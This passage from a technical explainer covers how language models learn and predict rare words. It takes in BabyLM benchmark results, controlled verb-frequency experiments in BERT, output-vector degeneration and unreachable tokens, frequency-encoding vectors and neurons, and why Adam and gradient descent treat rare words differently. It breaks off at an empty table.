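GPT-BERT, which is trained both to fill gaps and to predict the next word, came first with either corpus. Combining the two kinds of training alone doesn't explain this, because AntLM also combines them and came last with the 100-million-word corpus.

With the larger corpus, both autoregressive models beat all four masked models on meaning, while three of the four masked models beat both autoregressive models on agreement. The advantage on meaning did not hold for the smaller corpus, where OPT scored 78% and two of the masked models scored about 82%.

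The scoring method may put masked models at a disadvantage on tests of meaning. *LongTail-Swap* hides one subword token at a time, which inflates the scores of words split into several tokens, such as "souvenir". A rare word's score may therefore depend very little on whether the word fits the sentence. The team also tried hiding several tokens at once but generally got lower scores.

On the meaning task with 100 million training words, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest band of words as for the most frequent band. But the models also differ in their vocabularies and training methods, so their ranking does not isolate the effect of masked or autoregressive training.

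### Showing the model an example

A model may do badly on a rare word because it retained too little from training, even though it could use the word correctly when shown an example. To test this, the team put a training sentence containing the target word before each WordSwap sentence. They scored only the WordSwap sentence and treated correct and incorrect sentences the same way, so a general tendency to repeat recent words would not by itself favour the right answer.

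For words that occurred fewer than eight times in training, accuracy rose by an average of about 5 percentage points with either corpus. With 100 million training words, AntLM's accuracy rose by 13 points and OPT's by 6, but GPT-BERT's fell by 3.

The "blick" filter probably makes this gain larger than it would be for an arbitrary rare word, especially one that occurs only once, because the added sentence is then the same one Llama had already used to get the right answer. Adding an example usually lowered accuracy on more frequent words, and it also did so on the inflection and agreement tasks.

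### Share of the text or number of examples?

White and Arase found almost no drop in performance on rare words, while *LongTail-Swap* found a large one, even though both tested words that are very rare in English. How often such a word appears in a model's training text depends on the size of that text. A word at 1.2 on the Zipf scale, the lower limit of White and Arase's rare band, occurs about 0.016 times per million words. The table shows how often words would occur in training texts of three sizes if their frequencies matched those in general English.

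| Word | 10 million words | 100 million words | 10 trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the common band (4.05) | 112 | 1,120 | 112 million |
| Median of the middle band (2.85) | 7 | 71 | 7.1 million |
| Median of the rare band (1.85) | 0.7 | 7 | 710,000 |
| Lower limit of the rare band (1.2) | 0.16 | 1.6 | 160,000 |

Even the rarest words in White and Arase's test would occur about 160,000 times in a corpus of ten trillion words, but only once or twice in the larger BabyLM corpus. White and Arase therefore tested words that are rare in English, whereas *LongTail-Swap* tested words that appeared only a few times in the model's training data.

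Besides the number of examples, the tests differ in model size and tasks. The largest model White and Arase tested has more than 500 times as many parameters as a typical BabyLM model, and their test has no counterpart to WordSwap, the task with the steepest decline.

*LongTail-Swap* also compares models of similar size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. In the lowest frequency bands, the models trained on more text did better on words with the same count, even though each word made up a tenth of the share it had in the smaller corpus. The additional text probably taught them more about the words around it. This benefit may not continue indefinitely, since a model of fixed size could also lose what it learned from a single occurrence as the corpus grows.

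### Changing a verb's frequency on purpose

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence on the effect of the number of examples in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs, such as "threaten" and "announce", from a Wikipedia corpus of 2.3 billion tokens. They then put back just enough sentences for the singular and plural forms of each verb to occur *n* times each, and trained a new BERT model for each value of *n*.

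To test subject-verb agreement, they hid the verb and checked whether the model rated its singular or plural form higher. Their test sentences were grammatical but mostly meaningless, such as "The isometry in the gulf markets santa catalina island", so only the subject indicated which form was right. The error rates below are for subject-verb pairs that never occurred together in training.

| Occurrences of each form | Error rate |
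|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 3 | 48.9% |
| 10 | 45.1% |
| 30 | 30.8% |
| 100 | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 14.5% |

The model did no better than chance on words that occurred one to three times in the training text, and most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 occurrences. Wei and colleagues trained it for four times as many steps as the original BERT, on less text, so it probably went through every sentence more than 100 times. This repetition did not make up for having few different examples of a word.

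In a corpus of this size, words in White and Arase's rare band would occur between about 36 and 360 times, so many of them would fall on the steep part of BERT's learning curve. A model trained on ten trillion words would have far more examples of these words than the highest count in this experiment.

The BabyLM models scored above chance even on words that occurred once, possibly because their vocabularies split rare words into pieces. In Wei and colleagues' BERT, "threaten" and "threatens" are separate vocabulary entries, so the model's input doesn't show that one ends in "-s". A model that splits off the ending can use what it has learned from thousands of other verbs.

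An experiment in *LongTail-Swap* supports this explanation. The team trained models that shared a design but divided text differently, then averaged each model's scores over the three tasks. With 10 million training words, the model that treated each word as a single unit scored 72.0%, the one with 16,000 subword tokens scored 76.7%, and the one that read individual characters scored 81.8%. With 100 million words, they scored 79.6%, 84.3% and 85.7% respectively.

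*Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) found no comparable effect for nouns. The researchers tested hundreds of nouns in BERT, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, another autoregressive model, on ten tasks involving agreement and reflexive pronouns. Frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in performance between nouns, and nouns that occurred about 100 times did no worse than those that occurred a million times.

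This is consistent with the result for verbs. In a pair such as "The cat walks" and "The cat walk", the noun is the same in both sentences, so its probability largely cancels when the two are compared. The nouns also had about 100 occurrences, which is past the range where BERT's errors on verbs fell fastest. Yu and colleagues also showed that BERT and GPT-2 could learn much of a new noun's agreement behaviour from five sentences. However, they trained the models on those sentences alone, whereas in ordinary training a rare word's few examples are scattered among billions of other words.

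### When the wrong form is more common

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a model makes more errors when the wrong form of a word is more common than the correct one. In a BERT trained on the unaltered corpus, the error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent. "Combat" occurred 102 times as often as "combats", and the model was wrong on 79.6% of sentences that needed "combats".

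These figures alone do not prove that frequency causes the errors, because "combat" is also a noun and differs from "combats" in more than frequency. Wei and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with the 60 verbs, fixing the count of the correct form at 100 or 1,000 and varying the count of the wrong form from 1 to 10,000. The model made more errors as the count of the wrong form increased.

This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model can prefer a wrong sentence because it contains a more common word. White and Arase's results do not rule out this preference in larger models, because both words in each of their pairs came from the same frequency band. Studies that use the frequency-bias score look for the preference by comparing pairs whose correct sentence has the more common words with pairs whose correct sentence has the rarer ones.

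Errors caused by too few examples and errors caused by a common competitor seem to arise in different ways. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from BERT's internal numbers whether a verb form was singular or plural and which of the two the subject required. For verbs with few examples, the probe often misclassified the verb itself, and the combined errors of the two probes came close to BERT's own error rate, so BERT had apparently not learned which forms were singular and which were plural.

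When the wrong form was much more common, the probe recognised the correct form as well as before, but BERT still chose the wrong one, so the information was present in the model but did not determine its prediction. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether BERT had learned the agreement rule but frequency overrode it, or had not learned to apply the rule to these verbs. More text from the same sources would provide more examples of "combats", but "combat" would remain about a hundred times as common.

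## How does the output layer treat rare words?

The output layer stores a separate list of numbers for each vocabulary entry, the wᵢ in the formula for the logit, and training offers few chances to learn good numbers for a rare entry. As a result, some words could never be the first guess in some small, older models, but a search of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 found no such words. The output layer also lowers the scores of rare words in every context, which generally improves its predictions because rare words are less likely.

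### One training update

At each position, the slope of the loss with respect to a logit is pᵢ − 1 for the correct entry and pᵢ for every other entry. Training moves against the slope, so it pushes the correct logit up in proportion to 1 − pᵢ and every other logit down in proportion to its own probability. The upward push always equals the downward pushes combined. In the earlier example, "all", "the", "your" and "that" had probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the next word is "that", its logit is pushed up by 0.92, and the other three are pushed down by 0.44, 0.33 and 0.15.

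The logit depends on wᵢ · h, so these pushes also move the output vectors:

correct entry: wᵢ changes by +η(1 − pᵢ)h

every other entry: wᵢ changes by −ηpᵢh

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. The correct entry's vector moves towards *h*, the model's summary of the context, and all the other vectors move away from *h*.

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 entries, the model starts by giving each a probability of 1/50,000, and the training text has a million tokens. If the probabilities stayed at this level for one pass, training would push every entry away from other words' contexts by a total of about 20. It would push each word towards its own contexts by a total of roughly the number of times the word occurs, which is small for a rare word.

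Suppose also that the first number in *h* is 1 in every context, that each word's contexts have another 1 in a position reserved for that word, and that everything else cancels out over the text. The table gives the total change in a word's vector, leaving out the learning rate. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the changes for two words of the same frequency, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

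| Occurrences | Change in the shared number | Change in the word's own number | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19 | +1 | 0.997 |
| 10 | −10 | +10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | +80 | +100 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | +980 | +1,000 | 0.49 |

Two words that each occur once move in almost the same direction, even though they belong in different contexts. The shared number also falls for rare words and rises for common ones, so it comes to reflect frequency. In the earlier 50,000-word vocabulary that follows Zipf's law, only about the 4,400 most common words would be pushed up more than down at this stage.

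In real training, the probability of a rare word soon falls. This weakens the pushes away from contexts where the word doesn't occur, until they total about the same as the pushes towards contexts where it does. If a word occurs once in a million tokens and the model gives it a probability of 0.05 there, its vector gets one push of 0.95 towards that context. The pushes away also total about 0.95, but they are spread over the other 999,999 positions and average less than a millionth each, so nearly everything the vector can encode about where the word belongs comes from a single example.

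### Do the vectors of rare words drift together?

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, noticed this kind of drift in an English-to-German translation model. Its word vectors lay in a narrow cone, and the cosine similarity between two words was almost always positive. The vectors from Word2Vec, an older method of learning word meanings, spread out in all directions. Researchers call an uneven spread of directions anisotropy and often measure it as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors, which is close to zero when the spread is even.

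Their explanation, the representation degeneration account, starts with a word that never occurs in the training text. Training only pushes its vector away from contexts. If some direction points away from every *h*, the loss keeps falling however far the vector moves that way. In the invented case, lowering the shared number is such a direction. Gao and colleagues argue that one almost always exists in models with layer normalisation, which rescales *h* before the output layer.

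They then extend the argument to words that occur, but rarely. Two rare words are both absent from nearly all sentences, so nearly all of the loss affects their vectors in the same way, and their best positions are likely to be close together. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that keeping the vectors of rare tokens fixed during training reduced the degeneration of the whole vocabulary, which supports the idea that rare words drive the process.

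*Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports a related pattern in BERT-style models, whose vectors group by frequency after pre-training and narrow into a cone during fine-tuning.

*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl et al., 2026) proves that if two vocabulary entries never appear in the training data, their output vectors move closer together once the model gives both a low enough probability. The proof assumes simple gradient descent with weight decay. The vectors converge partly because, in each context, training pushes the higher-scoring entry down more, which narrows the difference between the two.

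They also examined Google's Gemma 3 models, whose vocabulary contains 99 entries deliberately left unused. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity was 0.78 among the unused entries and 0.09 among 100 randomly chosen others. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01.

This collapse may slow fine-tuning. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, with different sets of entries as variable names. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with English adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused entries. The unused entries also lacked any learned meaning, so the similarity of their vectors may not explain the whole delay.

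There is good reason to doubt that degeneration matters much for ordinary rare words. Most of Gemma's 262,144 vocabulary entries must be uncommon, so a random sample should consist mainly of rare ones. The average similarity in such a sample is 0.01 to 0.09, far too low for the vectors to form a narrow cone.

High similarity need not affect predictions either. Adding the same list of numbers *c* to every output vector raises all the logits in a context by c · h, and softmax turns them into exactly the same probabilities as before. Adam, the most common optimiser, can produce a shift of this kind. What matters for choosing between two words is the difference between their vectors:

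zₐ − z_b = (wₐ − w_b) · h + (bₐ − b_b)

In the invented case, the vectors of the two words that occur once have a cosine similarity of 0.997. The −19 they share cancels out when their scores are compared, so the words are distinguished by their remaining numbers. The danger is that these differences are small or inaccurate because they come from so few examples, and average cosine similarity does not measure that. Gao and colleagues proposed penalising similarity between vectors during training, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this penalty is not enough to solve the problem.

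### Words that can never be the first guess

The arrangement of the output vectors can also limit a word's probability. Suppose the vector for "poodle" lies exactly halfway between those for "dog" and "whippet". Ignoring the bias parameters, the logit of "poodle" is then the average of the other two in every context. If the logit is 5 for "dog" and 1 for "whippet", it is 3 for "poodle". The logit of "poodle" can never be higher than both of the others, and its probability can never exceed one third, even after a sentence that makes "poodle" the only sensible word.

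The same holds for any word whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved that a word inside the hull always gets a lower probability than at least one word on its edge. In the models they studied, rare words were at particular risk because their vectors were often short, and short vectors tend to lie inside the hull.

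They looked for such words in two kinds of LSTM trained on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, one with an ordinary output layer and one that averaged the results of several softmax functions. For each model, they found the highest probability that each interior word reached anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 largest of these values. For comparison, they did the same with a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences and has no output vectors.

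| Numbers per vector | Ordinary LSTM | Trigram model, same words | LSTM with several softmaxes | Trigram model, same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.004% | 20.7% | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 0.018% | 15.6% | 8.6% | 22.6% |
| 200 | 0.113% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 30.9% |

The ordinary LSTM hardly ever gave these words a noticeable probability, even though they were quite likely in some contexts, based on simple counts. With 200 numbers per vector, the other LSTM had overtaken the trigram model. Longer vectors can extend beyond the others in more directions, so fewer words end up inside the hull.

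The limit had little effect on the average loss. Demeter and colleagues took the second kind of LSTM, with 100 numbers per vector, and mixed in the trigram model's predictions where an interior word was likely. Perplexity on new text fell from 645.6 to 306.7 for the interior words, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 overall.

Their method of finding interior words was approximate, and they tuned it to flag at least 1,000 words in each model. The resulting counts of 2,009 to 6,155 words are therefore a poor measure of how common the problem was.

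Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test. For a given entry *t*, it searches for any *h* that satisfies

w_t · h + b_t > wᵢ · h + bᵢ for every other entry i

If no such *h* exists within a wide range of values, the entry can never be the first guess. The test includes the bias parameters because a large enough bias can make even an interior word the first guess.

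They tested seven language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and found no unreachable entries. They also tested 143 translation models and found unreachable entries in 13, all from one group of 32 models with 512 numbers per vector. These entries were mostly stray characters and fragments, such as "erecti", which came only from misspellings and unusual medical terms. The test also tended to need longer searches to prove that rare entries were reachable.

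*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformer language models and again found no unreachable words. The risk probably depends on the size of the vocabulary relative to the length of the vectors. GPT-2's smallest version has about 65 vocabulary entries for each number in *h*. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has about 49, but the 1-billion-parameter version has about 228, so small models with very large vocabularies would be the most useful to check next.

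A model may still predict a reachable entry poorly. The test shows that some *h* would make "poodle" the first guess, but the rest of the network may never produce that *h*. Grivas and colleagues suggest that some entries may be very hard to produce for this reason.

### A vector that stores word frequency

The learned list of numbers that GPT-2 adds to *h* in every context belongs to a final layer normalisation step, which BERT has too. Calling this list *c* and the rest of the result *h₀*, the logit (apart from BERT's bias parameters) becomes:

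zᵢ = wᵢ · h₀ + wᵢ · c

The second part is the same in every context, so it works like a separate bias parameter for each entry. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it tracks word frequency closely. They also removed *c* and used KL divergence to measure how far the models' average predictions moved from the word frequencies in their training text.

| Model | Rank correlation of wᵢ · c with frequency | KL divergence with *c* | KL divergence without *c* |
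|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Removing *c* made common words less probable and rare words more probable, bringing the predictions closer to equal probability for every word. Removing BERT's ordinary bias parameters, which could also store word frequencies, raised the divergence of BERT base only from 0.20 to 0.23, so most of the adjustment for frequency came from *c*.

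Frequency also accounts for some of BERT's anisotropy. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the direction of *c* from the output vectors of BERT base, their average cosine similarity fell from 0.15 to 0.09.

Further training can change the frequencies stored this way. After the team fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation of wᵢ · c with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation with frequency in the original training text fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

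*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens in GPT-2 tend to have longer output vectors, using wᵢ · *c* as a stand-in for a token's overall probability. This is the opposite of the pattern in the LSTMs, so short vectors are not a general feature of rare words. The longer vectors make sense if keeping a rare token's score low requires a large component pointing away from *c*.

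#### Why the vector is not an error

An accurate model has to lower the scores of rare words in every context, because a word's log probability depends on its overall frequency as well as its fit with the context. This lowering alone is therefore not evidence of frequency bias. The vector *c* supplies much of the frequency part. Without it, GPT-2 small greatly overestimates the probability of tens of thousands of rare entries, which together take a large share of the probability from common ones.

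The perplexity figures support this. Every size of GPT-2 predicted human text worse without *c*, and the perplexity of GPT-2 small rose from 19.4 to 65.9. Perplexity, like the KL divergence, is an average dominated by common words, so these results don't prove that *c* lowers each rare word's probability by exactly the right amount.

#### Weakening the vector when generating text

Kobayashi and colleagues also multiplied *c* by a number between 0 and 1 while GPT-2 generated text. They gave the model the first ten words of a web page and let it continue for up to 1,024 words. At each step, the model sampled from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

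Diversity is the share of word sequences in the output that were distinct, averaged over sequences of one to four words. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, and higher is better. The perplexity is the altered model's, measured on human text.

| Model | Multiplier for *c* | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 24.1 |
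| GPT-2 small | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 0 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 12.1 |

In GPT-2 xl, multiplying *c* by 0.7 made the text slightly more varied with almost no increase in perplexity. In GPT-2 small, multiplying it by 0.6 ruined the text. When *c* was weakened too far, the models produced more names, more repetition and more ungrammatical sentences.

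Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the larger models can produce more rare words without loss of quality because they predict more accurately where those words belong. This is plausible, but they did not measure accuracy on rare words. Another possible explanation is that weakening *c* has less effect in the larger models, since the KL figures show that it matters less there.

The benefit also depended on the sampling method. It appeared again when GPT-2 chose among the 50 most probable tokens, but not when it sampled from the full distribution, where halving *c* in GPT-2 xl lowered the MAUVE score from 0.82 to 0.61. Discarding the least probable tokens removes many rare words, and weakening *c* may restore some of them. If no tokens have been discarded, weakening *c* makes rare words too common.

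Kobayashi and colleagues compare their finding with logit adjustment, a method for classifiers whose categories differ greatly in frequency. The method adds the logarithm of each category's frequency to the logits during training and leaves it out afterwards. The resulting classifier does better when the evaluation weights all categories equally, but worse when it weights them by frequency. Removing *c* has a similar effect on the scores, so its benefit depends on whether the goal is to predict ordinary text or to treat all words alike.

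### Neurons that adjust for frequency

The vector *c* applies the same correction in every context, but a model should rely on word frequency more when the context is less informative. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that adjust this reliance in Pythia-410M, a GPT-style model with public training data. When the model's predictions were less certain, they were closer to the overall token frequencies.

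Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that adjust predictions according to token frequency. They held one last-layer neuron at a time at its average value and measured how the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while blocking the part of the logit change that varied with log frequency. For a few neurons, this removed much of the effect on the loss, so these neurons worked largely by raising or lowering tokens' logits according to how frequent the tokens are. Stolfo and colleagues call them token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

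When one of these neurons was more active, it moved the predictions towards the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants.

If so, rare tokens would get too little probability, but this is indirect evidence. When "the" is almost certain, moving the prediction towards overall frequencies also takes probability from a common word, even if the original prediction was right. Comparing average predictions with actual frequencies would be a more direct test.

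Later work suggests that models spread this adjustment over many parts. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examines outlier dimensions, the few positions in *h* that hold extreme values. In most of the models it covers, frequent tokens have higher output-vector values at those positions. Setting the positions to zero made the models predict frequent tokens less often and rarer ones more often. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises related work on neurons that matter for rare tokens. These neurons act together but are scattered through the network, with no sign of a separate module for rare words.

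### One direction for word frequency

Llama's final normalisation step doesn't add a vector like *c*, yet Llama models store word frequencies in their output layer too. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a single list of numbers *d* that satisfies

wᵢ · d ≈ ln(frequency of i) + a constant

The fit was good in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, where *d* explained 75% to 92% of the variation in log frequency. In Pythia, this relationship emerged within the first few hundred training steps. On this account, token frequency neurons are some of the parts that move *h* along *d*.

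Any *h* then splits into a multiple of *d*, which they call λ, and a remainder at right angles to it. The prediction becomes:

P(word | context) ∝ (frequency of the word)^λ × (a term from the remainder)

When λ is 1, a word 1,000 times rarer than another starts with a 1,000-fold disadvantage. At 0.44 the disadvantage is about 21-fold, and at 0 it disappears. In Llama-3.2-3B, λ was lower after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after the vaguer "In this world, we can find the". It also fell as the model processed more of a Wikipedia article, jumped when the text switched to a different article, and stayed high when the words were in random order.

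After about 250 tokens of an article, λ averaged 0.86 in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.44 with 3 billion and 0.17 with 8 billion, and was slightly negative with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues therefore regard the ordering of output vectors by frequency as a useful feature, whereas the degeneration account treats it as a defect.

A prediction with a low λ can still be affected by word frequency, because the remainder can produce scores that rise or fall with frequency even though it is at right angles to *d*. The fit also left out the rarest 30% of each vocabulary, the entries most likely to have poorly learned vectors.

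To test whether the models rely too much on frequency, Liu and colleagues reduced λ while the models solved school maths problems. In one problem, a boy called Aku invites four friends to a party, and the model has to work out how many cookies each child gets. After "There are 4 friends", Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave "invited" a probability of 16% and a comma a higher one. It continued with the comma and divided the cookies among the friends, leaving out Aku. When λ was reduced to 65% of its usual value, "invited" became the most probable next word, and the model counted Aku and got the right answer.

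This change raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.4% on 1,536 problems. Of the nine models tested, only this model and Gemma 3 12B improved by a statistically significant amount, and Liu and colleagues picked each model's best setting after seeing the results. Even a reliable gain would not prove the original probabilities were wrong, because a comma may well be the most common continuation of "There are 4 friends" in ordinary text.

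## How do the optimiser and weight decay affect rare words?

Models trained with plain gradient descent learn rare words very slowly. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, largely avoids this problem, but when training batches are small, it can converge to probabilities that are too low for rare words. Strong weight decay also raises the loss on rare words much more than on common ones.

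### Gradient descent and Adam

Both optimisers work from the gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for each of the model's numbers, how much the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient *g* from a batch of text and moves each number θ against its slope:

θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η is the same for every parameter, so a parameter with a small gradient changes little. A rare word's parameters usually have small gradients because few positions in the text push that word's score up.

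Adam sets the step size for each number separately. It keeps a running average *m* of the number's gradients and a running average *v* of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η × m / (√v + ε)

The square root of *v* is the typical size of the number's gradients over roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 20 steps when β₂ is 0.95 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. If all of a number's gradients were 1,000 times smaller, *m* and √v would both be 1,000 times smaller, and the step would hardly change.

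### Why gradient descent is slow on rare words

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain the difference with a toy model. Each word has one number to learn, and its share of the loss is proportional to its frequency *q*. After *t* steps of gradient descent:

remaining error = (1 − ηq)ᵗ × initial error

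The most common word limits the learning rate η, because a higher rate would overshoot on that word. Suppose η is just large enough to fit the most common word in one step. Under Zipf's law, the word of rank 10,000 is 10,000 times rarer, so halving its error takes about 6,900 steps.

Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves each number up or down by η, depending only on the sign of the gradient. Its steps do not depend on *q*, so in the toy model it learns every word equally fast.

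To see whether real models behave this way, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on WikiText-103, using the best constant learning rate they found for each optimiser. They sorted the vocabulary entries by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. In the earlier 50,000-word example, the group with the rarest words would contain about 34,000 of them. Adam lowered the loss on every group, while SGD made little or no progress on the rare ones. After 15,000 steps of SGD, or more than 50 passes through the text, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. The same differences between groups appeared on text the models had not been trained on.

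When a model has learned only how common each word is, as Chang and Bergen's models had early in training, its loss on rare entries is higher than before training. An entry that occurs once per million tokens then has a loss of 13.8, up from about 10.8. Training with SGD had apparently not got past this stage for the rarest entries.

In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tracked the rarest 5% of tokens. Under SGD, the loss on these tokens rose throughout training. Under AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, it rose sharply at first and then fell.

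#### The test on balanced data

Rare words differ from common ones in more than frequency, so the GPT-2 experiment alone does not prove that imbalance is the cause. Kunstner and colleagues therefore used images, where they could control how often each class occurred. They started with about 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits in ten classes, then copied pictures and added a small barcode in the corner of each copy. Each combination of digit and barcode formed a new class of five pictures.

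| Training pictures | Classes | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 10, with about 5,000 pictures each | Fits them | Fits them |
| Barcoded copies | 10,240, with 5 pictures each | Fits them within 200 steps | Fits them slightly faster |
| Both together | 10,250 | Almost no progress on the barcoded half | Progress on both halves |

Gradient descent easily learned classes of five pictures, but it learned them more slowly when the data also included classes 1,000 times as large. The slowdown therefore came from the imbalance rather than the small number of examples. The pattern was similar with photographs, where SGD and Adam performed about equally well when all classes were the same size, but Adam performed better when class sizes followed Zipf's law.

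The small models in these tests used all the training data at every step, so their slowness in learning rare classes does not come from batches that happen to miss those classes. Imbalance does not always cause this slowness, because gradient descent learned rare classes quickly when the inputs had almost nothing in common. In a language model, the lists of numbers that represent different contexts have a good deal in common, so an update for one word disturbs the scores of others.

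Gradient descent does eventually reduce the loss on rare classes. In a small artificial problem, the loss on the rarest classes fell below its starting value after about 1,000 steps and kept falling. For an idealised case, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on a class under gradient descent is proportional to 1/(*qt*), where *q* is the class's frequency and *t* is training time, so a class 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on *q*.

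### Why Adam can settle too low

Kar analyses a side effect of Adam's adjustable step size on rare words, using a model whose only parameters are a bias for each vocabulary entry. When a batch does not contain the entry, the slope of the loss with respect to its bias is the entry's predicted probability *p*, and training lowers the bias a little. When a batch of *B* tokens contains the entry once, the slope is p − 1/B, and training raises the bias a lot. Under SGD, the small decreases and large increases cancel when the predicted probability is correct, which is the calibration condition described earlier.

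Adam divides each push by √v, which is largest just after the entry has appeared, so the one large upward push shrinks the most. As the gap since the last appearance grows, *v* decays, and Adam divides the small downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers.

If an entry appears once every 100 batches and its predicted probability is exactly right, then under SGD one upward push of 99 units balances 99 downward pushes of 1 unit. Adam divides each push by √v. With β₁ at 0 and β₂ at 0.95, the upward step becomes about 4.5 times the learning rate. The downward steps grow from 0.05 to 0.5 times the learning rate before the entry next appears, and they add up to about 19.7 times the learning rate. The entry's probability therefore falls until it settles at about 22% of the correct value.

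The end point depends on a single quantity, κ, when the word appears at regular intervals and the intervals are long:

κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

predicted probability / q → κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

Since 1/(qB) is the average number of batches between appearances, κ measures that gap relative to the length of Adam's memory. The ratio is 0.77 when κ is 1, 0.58 when it is 2, and 0.22 when it is 5. The learning rate does not appear in the formula because it scales the upward and downward steps equally. Lowering it only makes the probability approach the same wrong value more slowly.

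The size of the bias varies greatly with the training settings. The table shows the calculation for an entry that makes up 1.2 of every million tokens.

| β₂ | Tokens per batch | κ | Share of the correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,096 | 10.2 | 3% |
| 0.999 | 4,096 | 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 4 million | 0.01 | 99.7% |

With β₂ at 0.95 and 4,096 tokens per batch, κ exceeds 1 for every word that occurs fewer than about 12 times per million tokens. In the 50,000-word example, these are the words beyond rank 7,200, which make up 86% of the vocabulary.

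Large-scale pre-training uses batches of millions of tokens. With a batch of four million, κ exceeds 1 only for vocabulary entries that make up fewer than about 1.25 in every 100 million tokens. An entry that rare would still occur about 125,000 times in ten trillion tokens, but this does not protect it, because the bias depends on the gap between occurrences. Kar expects the bias to matter more in fine-tuning, where batches are often small.

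The formula also implies that κ would be nearly seven times as large for a masked model such as BERT as for an autoregressive model with the same β₂ and the same amount of text per batch, though Kar does not discuss this. *B* counts only the positions that contribute to the loss, and in BERT's training about 15% of positions do.

#### Testing the prediction

Real words do not arrive at regular intervals. When Kar simulated random arrivals, the formula worked reasonably well for κ below 1 but understated the bias for κ above 1. When κ was near 5, entries got about 3% of their correct probability instead of the predicted 22%. Some gaps are far longer than average, and the total downward movement grows faster than the length of the gap.

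Kar then trained a small language model on an artificial language of 2,048 tokens, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The training set had about 520,000 examples, in batches of 256. A token counts as rare here if its expected count is below 0.05 per batch, or below about 100 in the whole set. The table gives the log ratio introduced earlier as a test of calibration, and the KL divergence of the model from the true language.

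| Optimiser | Mean log ratio, rare entries | Typical share of correct probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
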